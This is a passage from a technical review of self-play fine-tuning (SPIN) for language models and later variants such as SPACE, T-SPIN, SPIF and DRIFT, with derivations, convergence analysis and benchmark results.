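The scoring function that minimises the pairwise loss is the logarithm of the density ratio plus a constant. Setting this equal to $\lambda \log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$ and solving for $\pi_{t+1}$ gives the formula. Each round multiplies the model's probabilities by the density ratio raised to the power $1/\lambda$, then rescales them to sum to one.

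### One update on three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The demonstrators write them with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model generates them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The density ratios, demonstrators over model, are 3, 1 and 0.2.

With $\lambda = 1$, the update multiplies each of the model's probabilities by its ratio, which gives the demonstrators' distribution in one round. With $\lambda = 2$, it multiplies by the square roots of the ratios instead, which gives 0.346, 0.300 and 0.224. Dividing by their sum, 0.870, gives about 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26. The second response becomes slightly more likely, even though the model already wrote it as often as the demonstrators did, because some of the probability lost by the third response goes to it.

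With $\lambda = 0.1$, the update raises the ratios to the tenth power. Since $3^{10}$ is 59,049, the first response gets more than 99.99% of the probability. The second round repeats the calculation from each new distribution.

| $\lambda$ | After one exact round | After two exact rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27, 0.33, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.40, 0.34, 0.26 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
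| 0.5 | 0.85, 0.14, 0.01 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 |
| 0.1 | almost all on the first | almost all on the third |

The model does not settle in the last two rows. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it overshoots and then returns exactly to where it began. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the first round makes the third response so improbable that its density ratio becomes very large, so the second round gives it nearly all the probability, even though demonstrators write it least often.

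### Which values of λ converge

The paper doesn't say which values of $\lambda$ make exactly solved rounds converge, but the answer can be derived from Theorem 5.4. For two responses $a$ and $b$, let $D_t$ measure how far the model's relative preference for $a$ is from the demonstrators':

$$D_t = \log \frac{\pi_t(a \mid x)}{\pi_t(b \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_E(a \mid x)}{\pi_E(b \mid x)}$$

Take the logarithm of the update for each response and subtract one from the other. The rescaling constant cancels, leaving

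$$D_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right) D_t$$

The discrepancy shrinks to zero only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which requires $\lambda > 1/2$. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the model approaches the demonstrators' distribution gradually from one side. When $\lambda$ is between 1/2 and 1, the model overshoots by less each round. At exactly 1/2 it alternates forever between two distributions, and below 1/2 the discrepancy grows every round. Chen and colleagues write that Theorem 5.4 confirms convergence to the demonstrators' distribution, but this is true only when $\lambda > 1/2$.

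The paper's experiments used smaller coefficients, 0.1 for the first three rounds and 5.0 for the fourth (Appendix B, where the coefficient is written as $\beta$). At 0.1 the factor is −9, so solving a round exactly would multiply every discrepancy by nine and reverse its direction. Benchmark scores rose in all of those rounds, so each must have stopped well short of the optimum.

The training settings make that plausible. Each round ran for two epochs, or passes through the data, at a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, later reduced to $10^{-7}$. With 64 pairs per update, the first round had about 1,560 updates. The theorem gives the direction of training, but how far the model moves depends largely on the number of updates and the learning rate.

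Stopping early does not solve every problem with SPIN. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) and *SPACE* (2025) both report that its training can be unstable from round to round, and each proposes a different loss.

### The 2024 experiment

Chen and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Hugging Face had made it by running SFT on Mistral-7B with UltraChat200k, a dataset of about 200,000 dialogues. Chen's team drew 50,000 prompts from the same dataset, using only the opening exchange of each dialogue, so SPIN had no demonstrations beyond those used in SFT. They ran four rounds, numbered 0 to 3 in the paper.

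The main test was the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard of the time, which averaged scores on six benchmarks. They cover science questions (ARC), resistance to common falsehoods (TruthfulQA), ambiguous pronouns (Winogrande), school mathematics (GSM8K), everyday situations (HellaSwag) and academic knowledge (MMLU).

| Model | ARC | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
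| After SFT | 60.41 | 43.73 | 74.19 | 26.76 | 82.85 | 60.92 | 58.14 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 63.40 | 49.18 | 72.69 | 35.10 | 84.38 | 60.03 | 60.80 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 65.19 | 55.17 | 72.30 | 35.78 | 84.96 | 59.34 | 62.12 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 65.96 | 54.91 | 73.56 | 38.06 | 85.41 | 59.93 | 62.97 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 65.87 | 54.90 | 73.72 | 38.97 | 85.54 | 59.99 | 63.16 |
| DPO instead of SPIN | 63.65 | 55.19 | 72.61 | 33.43 | 84.44 | 58.52 | 61.31 |

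The average rose by 2.66 points in the first round, 1.32 in the second, 0.85 in the third and 0.19 in the fourth. TruthfulQA and GSM8K account for more than three quarters of the total gain, while scores on Winogrande and MMLU ended slightly lower than they started. On MT-Bench, which scores answers in multi-turn conversations out of 10, the model's score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 after three rounds.

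Chen and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was reaching its limit. They may be right, but they also cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds and multiplied $\lambda$ by 50 for the last one. Both adjustments make the model change less, even if it could still improve.

The DPO model in the table started from the same SFT model and was trained on about 62,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4. SPIN came within about half a point of the DPO model's average after one round and passed it after two, with higher scores on four of the six benchmarks. This is a good result for a method that used no new data, although SPIN had several rounds of training and DPO only one. The comparisons still added something beyond the demonstrations, because running DPO on them after SPIN's fourth round raised the average to 64.05 and the TruthfulQA score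 by about five points.

SPIN's main additional computation is sampling. On a machine with eight A100 GPUs, generating 50,000 responses took 1.45 hours per round. Training took 4.32 hours in the first round and 8.64 hours in each later round, so the full run took about 36 hours.

### Extra epochs, more data and older samples

SPIN also trains the starting model further, but the extra training alone seems unlikely to explain its gains. One more epoch of SFT on UltraChat200k lowered the average from 58.14 to 57.23, and Mistral-7B gained no more than about a point from second and third epochs of SFT on the full dataset. By contrast, results from SPIN's first round improved as the number of pairs rose from 14,000 to 26,000 and then 50,000, with one epoch at each size.

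The researchers also trained the first round for more epochs to see whether this could replace the second round. Most of the improvement came within two epochs. Further epochs didn't hurt the model, but they didn't raise its score to the second round's level. The researchers conclude that SPIN needs repeated rounds.

However, the test does not quite isolate the benefit of fresh samples, because the second round also had twice as many pairs as the first. Each round after the first combined 50,000 new samples with the 50,000 from the previous round.

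Keeping old samples also departs from the algorithm as the paper lists it, which uses only the latest model's responses. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, point out that the released code draws rejected responses evenly from the two previous models. The reference model in the loss is still only the latest one, which they consider inconsistent. It also changes the update in Theorem 5.4. If $m$ is the even mixture of the two models, the same derivation gives

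$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{m(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Alami and colleagues tested the mixture on Gemma 2B, a smaller model, using a version of SPIN that adds a slight pull towards the original model. After three rounds, the leaderboard average was 47.60 with samples from two models and 46.69 with samples from one. GSM8K accounted for more than half of that difference.

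Some of the difference between the two set-ups could be chance. They are the same in the first round, because there is only one earlier model to sample from, yet their GSM8K scores differed by 1.1 points. By the third round the difference was 3.1 points, so the older samples probably helped, but the evidence comes from a single small model.

### Where the "human" responses came from

No person wrote the responses in UltraChat, although Chen and colleagues repeatedly describe the demonstrations as human responses and base their game on telling a human's writing from a model's. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023) explains that the dataset's creators connected two copies of ChatGPT, instructed one to behave like a user and had the other reply. Chen and colleagues do mention, when describing the data, that the dialogues came from OpenAI's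 Turbo APIs.

The experiment therefore tested SPIN on outputs from a teacher model, ChatGPT. This makes it easier to accept the assumption that the demonstrations are better than the model's own samples, since ChatGPT was generally a better writer than a 7-billion-parameter model that had just been through SFT. The paper has no experiment on human-written demonstrations, which may vary more in style and quality than one model's answers, so it leaves open how well SPIN works on them.

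The sample outputs show signs of the teacher. One prompt is a question about how economic growth in Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbours. In the demonstration, the writer says they have no access to the latest data and suggests official statistics. The SFT model's response refers to "the given material", although the prompt includes none.

After three rounds of SPIN, the response opens with a disclaimer much like the teacher's. It then cites a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC and gives projected growth of 2.3% a year for Horsham, against 2.8% for south-east England. The paper includes no check of these figures. In this example, the model learned the disclaimer more reliably than the caution that should go with it.

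In another example, the model must say whether two addresses in Bonn are the same place, and the supplied text shows that they are not. The SFT model and the model after one round both get this wrong, and the latter also makes up a story about the institute changing its name. The models from the next two rounds answer correctly.

### Use in NeMo-Aligner and for image models

NVIDIA included SPIN in NeMo-Aligner, its software for training large models on many GPUs. In *NeMo-Aligner*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used SPIN in place of SFT rather than after it. They started from the Mistral-7B base model and ran one round of one epoch on 50,000 UltraChat samples, without reusing old responses. The resulting model scored 7.04 on MT-Bench, which they compare with 6.64 for the SFT version of Zephyr. Their own best SFT run from the same base model scored 6.77, which narrows the advantage to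 0.27.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, adapted the loop to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. SPIN needs the probability of a finished output, but a diffusion model can reach the same image along too many paths to add up their probabilities. The adapted method compares whole paths instead. At each step, it rewards the new model for predicting the demonstration's path more accurately than the previous model did, and for predicting the sampled image's path less accurately.

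They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the preferred images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of image pairs with human choices. Other image models had generated both images in each pair, so these demonstrations were also machine-made, though people had selected them. After three rounds, the average PickScore, an automatic estimate of human preference, rose from 21.20 to 22.00. SFT reached 21.45, and the researchers' own DPO run reached 21.89 despite also using the rejected images.

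SPIN's clearest lead over DPO was on another automatic measure, the Aesthetic score, where its image won for 86.8% of prompts. On PickScore, it won for 62.4%. The 62.4% is the more meaningful figure because Yuan and colleagues found that, in a sample of Pick-a-Pic, PickScore matched people's choices 74% of the time, while the Aesthetic score matched them only 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

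## Why self-play training becomes unstable and how later methods change the loss

Chen and colleagues reported that SPIN's average benchmark score rose in all four rounds, but later researchers found the training less steady. *SPACE* reports that SPIN, starting from the Mistral-7B base model, scored 38.3 on GSM8K after the first round, then 32.9, 40.3, 34.9 and 34.7. Differences in set-up may partly explain the conflicting results. Chen's team reused each round's samples in the next round and lowered the learning rate halfway through, whereas *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, from the same group as *SPACE*, used only 50,000 fresh samples per round.

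The later papers attribute the instability to the loss itself. Their formulas are easier to compare with a symbol for the log ratio between the new model and the last one:

$$\rho_\theta(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}$$

SPIN's reward for a response is then $\lambda \rho_\theta(x, y)$. Its loss for a demonstration $y$ and a sample $y'$ is $-\log \sigma\big(\lambda\rho_\theta(x, y) - \lambda\rho_\theta(x, y')\big)$.

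### When samples match the demonstrations

If the model's sample repeats the demonstration word for word, the two log ratios are equal, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.693 for every policy. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* and *SPACE* both build on this case, arguing that as the model improves, demonstrations lose their advantage over samples, the loss becomes a constant that any policy minimises, and training can drift.

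This is true of a single identical pair, but not of SPIN's average loss. Even a model that writes exactly as the demonstrators do will rarely repeat a particular demonstration, so most pairs contain two different texts from the same distribution. By the symmetry argument behind Theorem 5.2, the policy that generated the samples then minimizes the average logistic loss, and it is the only policy that does so because the logistic loss is strictly convex.

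Once the distributions of human and model responses match, the linear version of the loss becomes constant, because the two average scores are equal for any scoring function. *SPACE* also writes SPIN's loss as a difference between two losses, one for each response. That expression averages to zero for every policy once the distributions match, but Chen's team used a different loss.

When the model's samples closely match the human demonstrations, the average gradient is close to zero, but each pair still raises the probability of the demonstration and lowers that of the sample. These updates are mostly noise, and a model trained twice on the same pairs can lower the loss by memorising which text had which label.

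### A higher reward with a lower probability

SPIN's reward measures how much more probable a response has become since the last round, whereas generation depends on how probable it is now. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and a demonstration's log-probability rises from −60 to −55 while a sample's falls from −40 to −42, the demonstration has the higher reward (0.5 against −0.2), but the model is still about 440,000 times more likely to generate the sample.

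*Triplets Better Than Pairs* measured this mismatch on SPIN's second-round training data. In nearly half of the cases, the response with the higher reward had the lower log-probability. This is less bad than it sounds, because even a model that imitated the demonstrators perfectly would produce a similar figure. Its samples would come from the same distribution as the demonstrations, so the demonstration would be less probable than the sample in about half the pairs. Log-probability also falls with every extra token, so a long demonstration tends to score lower than a short sample.

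More worryingly, *SPACE* reports that the rewards of demonstrations and samples both fell during SPIN's first round, and the gap between them grew only because the samples' rewards fell faster. The reward is the log ratio of a response's current probability to its probability at the start of the round, so the demonstrations had become less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement.

### Rewards without a limit

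When demonstrations are always preferred, the logistic loss can keep falling as the margins widen, and SPIN's loss doesn't cap the reward. Li and colleagues tracked the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient behind each update. Under SPIN, it started near $10^4$ and fell rapidly to about $10^{-4}$.

The form of the loss can explain this kind of fall. It multiplies each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at the start. For that weight alone to shrink by a factor of $10^8$, the margin would have to reach about 19, which means the two log ratios would differ by about 190 when $\lambda = 0.1$. Most of the learning would happen early in the round, and later updates would barely change the model.

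### Mixing in earlier models

Alami and colleagues tried to steady SPIN by penalising distance from the initial model $\pi_0$ as well as from the last one. They give the two KL penalties weights of $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. The combined penalty equals, up to a constant, the KL divergence from a single new reference model:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha}$$

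This geometric mixture replaces $\pi_t$ in the denominators of SPIN's loss. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives SPIN, and $\alpha = 0$ gives DPO with a fixed reference model and demonstrations as the chosen responses. The researchers found that the model stayed too close to its starting point with $\alpha$ below 0.8, so they reported results for $\alpha = 0.95$.

The change limits how far the model drifts over several rounds, but it does not bound the reward. The pull is also very weak. Suppose that each round reaches its exact minimum and all samples come from the last model. If the loop settles, the log-odds between any two responses are a weighted average of the demonstrators' and the initial model's, and the initial model's weight is

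$$\frac{\lambda(1-\alpha)}{1 + \lambda(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, that weight is 0.5%. The loop converges only if $\lambda$ exceeds $1/(1+\alpha)$, or about 0.51, which is slightly above SPIN's threshold of 0.5. Any stabilising effect must therefore come from the penalty slowing training that stops well short of the minimum.

Their other change, which relates more directly to the vanishing advantage, is to draw rejected responses from several past models. Samples from older models can still be distinguished from the demonstrations after the newest samples no longer can. In the extreme version, called fictitious play, every past model contributes equally. On MT-Bench this improved plain SPIN in writing, roleplay and science. Combined with the geometric mixture, it gave marginal gains in writing, humanities and science and a slight loss in reasoning.

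They also tried to draw the rejected responses from the geometric mixture itself, so that the sampler would match the reference model. This is hard because a language model samples one token at a time. Mixing the two models' next-token probabilities and rescaling at every step yields a different distribution from the target, since the rescaling factor depends on the tokens so far. They trained a separate sampler with GFlowNet fine-tuning, but performance declined from the second round onwards.

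### SPACE and absolute rewards

The method in *SPACE* drops the comparison within pairs. It uses noise-contrastive estimation, a technique that learns a distribution by training a classifier to separate real data from noise. Here the demonstrations are the data and the model's samples are the noise. With equal numbers of each, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\rho_\theta(x, y)\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\left[\log \sigma\big(-\rho_\theta(x, y')\big)\right]$$

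The loss now has separate terms for making a demonstration more probable than it was under the last model and making a sample less probable. If the same text is both a demonstration and a sample, the two terms push its probability in opposite directions, and their sum is smallest when that probability does not change.

| Log ratio of a text that is both demonstration and sample | SPIN loss | SPACE loss |
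|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 2.254 |
| 5 | 0.693 | 5.013 |

The separate terms also penalise a fall in the demonstration's probability. In the earlier worked example, log ratios of +2 and −2 gave the same DPO loss as log ratios of −2 and −6, but the SPACE loss is 0.25 for the first pair and 2.13 for the second. In the paper's measurements, the demonstrations' rewards rose under SPACE.

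At the minimum, the derivative of the two terms for each response is zero. This gives $\sigma(\rho_\theta) = \pi_E/(\pi_E + \pi_t)$, so $\rho_\theta = \log(\pi_E/\pi_t)$ and $\pi_\theta = \pi_E$. An exact round therefore reaches the demonstrators' distribution, and the paper proves that another exact round stays there. SPIN with $\lambda = 1$ has the same minimum.

Until training reaches the minimum, the loss pushes a response's log-probability in the direction of $\pi_E - \pi_\theta$, which is upwards if demonstrators write the response more often than the current model does. The paper's gradient theorem uses the probability under the previous round's model instead of the current one, which is correct only at the start of a round.

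SPACE does not fix the other two faults. Its reward is still a ratio to the previous model, and $-\log \sigma(\rho)$ still decreases as a demonstration's log ratio grows, however large the ratio gets, so the reward is unbounded on separable data.

The researchers also varied the number of samples per demonstration. Using three samples instead of one raised the average score after the first round from 50.2 to 51.3, but by the third round both versions scored 51.8. Seven samples did no better than three. Generation and training took 11.3 hours per round with three samples and about four with one, so the researchers kept using one.

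### T-SPIN and a response from the initial model

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* introduces T-SPIN, which changes SPIN in two ways. It adds a third response $y_0$, sampled once from the initial model, and it removes the reference model from the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-SPIN}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}\right) + \eta \log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

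The first term ranks the demonstration above the latest sample, and the second ranks the latest sample above the initial model's. The second term, called the historical advantage, is meant to keep the loss informative once new samples resemble the demonstrations. It also assumes, without anyone having compared the two responses, that the current model's response is better than the initial model's. The experiments used $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, except in the first round, where $\eta = 0$ because both samples come from the same model.

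An ablation supports using the historical term. From the second round to the fifth, GSM8K scores stayed between 40.6 and 40.7 with the term, but were 29.9, 39.0, 41.7 and 38.1 without it. After five rounds, the average across ten benchmarks was 43.5 with the term and 41.8 without it.

Removing the reference model fixes the mismatch by definition, because the reward is now the log-probability. In SPIN's derivation, this replaces the penalty for moving away from the previous model with an entropy bonus, which favours spreading probability evenly over all responses. The loss then no longer keeps the policy close to a model that already writes well.

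The cost shows up in the exact solution. Without the historical term, the score that minimises the loss is still the log density ratio, but it now has to equal $\lambda \log \pi_\theta$ plus a constant. This gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

In the earlier three-response example, the demonstrators' probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the model's were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, one exact round changes the model's probabilities to 0.71, 0.24 and 0.05, and the next returns them to the original 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the model already matched the demonstrators, the exact solution would give every possible response the same probability.

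In practice, training stops long before this point, and the low learning rate keeps the model close to where it started. In the paper's test, a version of T-SPIN that kept the reference model scored lower in every round. Removing the reference helped in this set-up, but it also made the loss depend more on stopping early.

### SPIF and bounded targets

Li and colleagues address the missing limit with SPIF, which replaces the logistic loss with squared errors around fixed targets $R$ and $-R$:

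$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIF}}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\left[\big(\lambda\rho_\theta(x, y) - R\big)^2\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\left[\big(\lambda\rho_\theta(x, y') + R\big)^2\right] + \tfrac{\zeta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\rho_\theta^2\right]$$

The last average is over demonstrations and samples together, and it keeps the new model close to the last one. Leaving that term aside, and letting the reward take any value, the best reward is

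$$r^*(x, y) = R \cdot \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x) - \pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_E(y \mid x) + \pi_t(y \mid x)}$$

This is the bounded reward of Sikchi and colleagues, shifted so that it is zero where the two distributions agree. For a response that demonstrators write a million times as often as the model does, SPIN's optimal score is 13.8, while SPIF's stays just below $R$. The squared loss also handles pairs in which the demonstration and the sample are identical, because the two errors then add up to $R^2 + (\lambda\rho)^2$, which is smallest when the text's probability doesn't change.

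One step in SPIF's derivation is approximate because it omits the constant $Z(x)$, which cancels in a pairwise loss but not in a squared error on a single response.

Li and colleagues report that SPIF's rewards are much smaller than SPIN's and that its gradient norm stays between about $10^1$ and $10^2$. Part of this difference comes from $\lambda$, which was 0.001 for SPIF and, following the SPIN paper's recommended settings, 0.1 for SPIN in the first rounds. The same change in probability therefore produces a reward a hundred times smaller in SPIF. At the start of a round, SPIN multiplies the difference between the two log-probability gradients by 0.05, and SPIF multiplies it by 0.0005. The smaller multiplier alone would reduce a gradient norm of $10^4$ to $10^2$. The later collapse of SPIN's gradient norm to $10^{-4}$ is better evidence of a problem, because the difference in $\lambda$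 would not explain it.

The published settings also suggest that the bounded targets do little to limit the log ratio. A reward of 0.5 at $\lambda = 0.001$ corresponds to a log ratio of 500, which is too large to restrain much. In the formula as printed, with $\zeta = 0.001$, the last term lowers the log ratio that minimizes the loss for a demonstration from 500 to about 1. In an ablation on Qwen3-4B, removing that term lowered the HellaSwag score by 1.9 points and the scores on the other three benchmarks by less than half a point each. The targets still matter somewhat, since $R = 2$ and $R = 0.125$ both gave lower average scores than $R = 0.5$.

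### Self-play as adversarial imitation learning

SPIF comes out of a wider account of these methods. Adversarial imitation learning, developed mainly for robots and simulated control, trains a scorer to separate an expert's behaviour from a learner's while the learner tries to earn a high score. Li and colleagues describe self-play with the same kind of game:

$$\max_r \min_\pi \;\; g\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right]\Big) - \psi(r)$$

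The link function $g$ increases with the gap between average scores, and the regulariser $\psi$ restricts or penalises the scores. Together they determine which distance between the two distributions the learner minimises. The table includes two older imitation methods, GAIL and IQ-Learn, for comparison.

| Method | Link function $g(t)$ | Regulariser $\psi(r)$ | Distance minimised |
|---|---|---|---|
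| Linear SPIN | $t$ | scores must lie within $\pm R$ | Total variation |
| SPIN | $-\log(1 + e^{-t})$ | scores must lie within $\pm R$, with $R$ arbitrarily large | KL divergence |
| SPIF | $t$ | $\frac{c}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r^2] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^2]\big)$ | $\chi^2$ divergence from an even mixture |
| GAIL | $t$ | $\mathbb{E}[r - \log(2 - e^{-r})]$ | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
| IQ-Learn | $t$ | $\mathbb{E}[r^2]$ | $\chi^2$ divergence |

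The $\chi^2$ divergence averages squared relative differences in probability. SPIF measures it between the demonstrators' distribution and an equal mixture of that distribution and the model's, so it stays finite even if the demonstrators and the model never write the same response. In the regulariser, $c = 1/R$. SPACE is missing from the classification but belongs next to GAIL, because its loss is the standard classifier loss from generative adversarial networks, which leads to the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

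The KL result in SPIN's row comes from a separate proof based on SPIN's exact update. The game applies the link function to the gap between averages, while SPIN applies it to each pair and then averages. An increasing function of the gap is largest where the gap is largest, so the game as written would give total variation for SPIN too. The separate proof shows that when $\lambda \ge 1$, each round multiplies the KL divergence from the demonstrators' distribution to the model's by at most $1 - 1/\lambda$. SPIN usually sets $\lambda$ to 0.1, which is outside that range.

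The main theorem concerns the game with the link $g(t) = t$. Write $J(\pi, r)$ for the gap between the demonstrators' average score and the policy's, and let $\bar\pi$ and $\bar r$ be the averages of the policies and scoring functions over $K$ rounds. With suitable step sizes,

$$\max_r J(\bar\pi, r) - \min_\pi J(\pi, \bar r) \;\le\; \mathcal{O}\left(\frac{(D + B)\, R^2}{\sqrt{K}}\right)$$

The left side is the duality gap, and $D$ and $B$ measure how far the starting policy and score can be from their targets. The demonstrators' policy makes $J$ zero, so the second term on the left is never positive. Therefore, no permitted scoring function can separate the average policy from the demonstrators by more than the bound. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

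Li and colleagues cite the factor $R^2$ as a reason to bound rewards. Part of the benefit again comes from the units, since halving every permitted score also halves the gap that the theorem measures. In the proof, the policy's share of the bound before dividing by $K$ is $KR^2/(2\lambda) + \lambda D$. If $\lambda$ is chosen in proportion to $R$, this share grows with $R$ rather than $R^2$, which removes the rest of the benefit for the policy.

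The guarantee also does not cover SPIN's logistic loss. It assumes realisability, meaning the model can represent the demonstrators' distribution exactly and the permitted scores include the true reward. It applies to the average policy, which amounts to picking one of the $K$ models at random for each response, whereas developers use the last model.

That difference can be large. In the three-response example with $\lambda = 0.5$, SPIN alternates forever between the probabilities (0.85, 0.14, 0.01) and (0.20, 0.30, 0.50). Their average, about (0.52, 0.22, 0.25), is closer to the demonstrators' (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) than either model is. A bound that shrinks with $\sqrt{K}$ also guarantees little after three rounds, the number used in the main experiments. A six-round run of SPIF levelled off after the third round, which fits the view that imitation can improve a model only up to a point.

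### Weighting tokens and samples unequally

All of these losses treat each response as a unit, although a rejected sample may be mostly right. Le, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Self-Play with Importance-Aware Guidance for Large Language Models*, point out that rejected samples contain more good tokens as the model improves. Their method, SWIFT, uses a stronger teacher model to estimate a separate weight for each token in the loss. It therefore loses one advantage of SPIN, which needs no other model once the demonstrations exist.

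Liao, Song and Lu's *DRIFT* decides which tokens matter without a teacher. It finds the longest common subsequence of the demonstration and the sample, which is the longest series of tokens that occurs in both in the same order, with or without gaps. It then removes this subsequence from both responses and applies SPIN's loss to the remaining tokens. Liao, Song and Lu tested the method on summarisation.

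Suppose the demonstration is "Anna will meet Tom at six" and the sample is "Anna will call Tom at seven", with each word as one token. The common subsequence is "Anna will Tom at". The remaining tokens are "meet" and "six" in the demonstration and "call" and "seven" in the sample.

Removing the shared opening has no effect on SPIN's loss. "Anna will" follows the same context in both responses, so its log ratios are equal and cancel. "Tom at" follows different contexts, so SPIN raises its probability after "Anna will meet" and lowers it after "Anna will call", although the words are correct in both places. Masking prevents this, but it matches tokens rather than meanings, so it can also remove a comma or an article that the two responses share by accident.

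If the sample equals the demonstration, nothing is left to compare and the masked loss provides no signal. DRIFT's second loss still does:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OAL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{v \in V(y)} \log \max_j \, \pi_\theta(y'_j = v \mid x, y'_{<j})\right]$$

Here $V(y)$ is the set of distinct tokens in the demonstration. For each one, the loss raises the token's probability at the position in the model's own response where it was most probable. This rewards the right vocabulary in any order. A summary that says "Tom will meet Anna" could do well on this loss even if the demonstration says "Anna will meet Tom", so the model has to learn the order from the masked loss.

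*Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026) works with whole models rather than tokens. It argues that self-play methods waste information by relying on the current model and leaving earlier checkpoints unused. Fictitious play already uses past models as opponents. The paper's method, TPAW, also puts them on the same team as the main player, which learns to tell demonstrations from samples. TPAW then combines the two teams with adaptive weighting.

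## Training a separate reward model on demonstrations against model samples

SPIN and its variants keep the reward inside the policy, as a ratio between its probabilities and those of an earlier version. An older approach uses two networks. A reward model learns to score demonstrations above the policy's own samples, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to earn high scores. The loop has four steps:

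1. Sample responses from the current policy.
2. Train the reward model to score the demonstrations above those samples.
3. Update the policy so that its responses score higher, usually with a KL penalty.
4. Return to the first step with the updated policy.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. The loop above follows generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016. GAIL's reward model is a classifier, called the discriminator, that distinguishes an expert's behaviour from a learner's.

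### What the discriminator rewards

Let $D(x, y)$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $y$ is a demonstration rather than a sample. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\left[\log D(x, y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\left[\log\big(1 - D(x, y')\big)\right]$$

With unlimited data the best discriminator is $\pi_E/(\pi_E + \pi)$, and its log-odds are the logarithm of the density ratio. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, use these log-odds as the reward, which makes the policy's average reward

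$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_E)$$

SFT minimises the KL divergence in the other direction, averaged over demonstrations. Here the average is over the policy's own responses, so the policy is penalised heavily for writing what demonstrators would not, and much less for leaving out some of what they do write. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference with a toy teacher whose probability distribution has several peaks and a student that can represent only one. SFT spread the student's probability over all the teacher's outputs, while adversarial training concentrated it on a region the student could match.

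The formula holds only while the discriminator is up to date with the policy. If the policy changes and the discriminator does not, the denominator still describes the old policy, and maximising the reward no longer amounts to imitation.

### Uses and costs of a second network

A separate reward model can score any response to any prompt, including prompts without demonstrations. It can therefore pick the best of many samples without further training of the policy. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tested this with PARED, whose discriminator takes only eight features of a response as input, including its length and its helpfulness and harmlessness as rated by another model. They trained one discriminator on answers that GPT-5.1 wrote for adults and another on answers it wrote for children. The discriminators scored a random demonstration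 higher than a random sample 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children.

That accuracy helped less than one might expect in choosing among a model's own samples. When the discriminator chose the best of 16 samples from GPT-OSS-20B, a judge preferred its choice to a random sample in 58% of non-tied pairs. Distinguishing demonstrations from samples is a different task from ranking a model's samples by quality. Wiliński and colleagues also note that the 16 samples tended to be alike, so the discriminator had few distinct options.

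A separate reward model also suits models that reason before they answer. Demonstrations often contain only the final answer. Computing an implicit reward requires the probability of that answer, which is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) points out that nobody can compute this sum in practice. A separate reward model avoids the sum because it can score the answer and ignore the reasoning.

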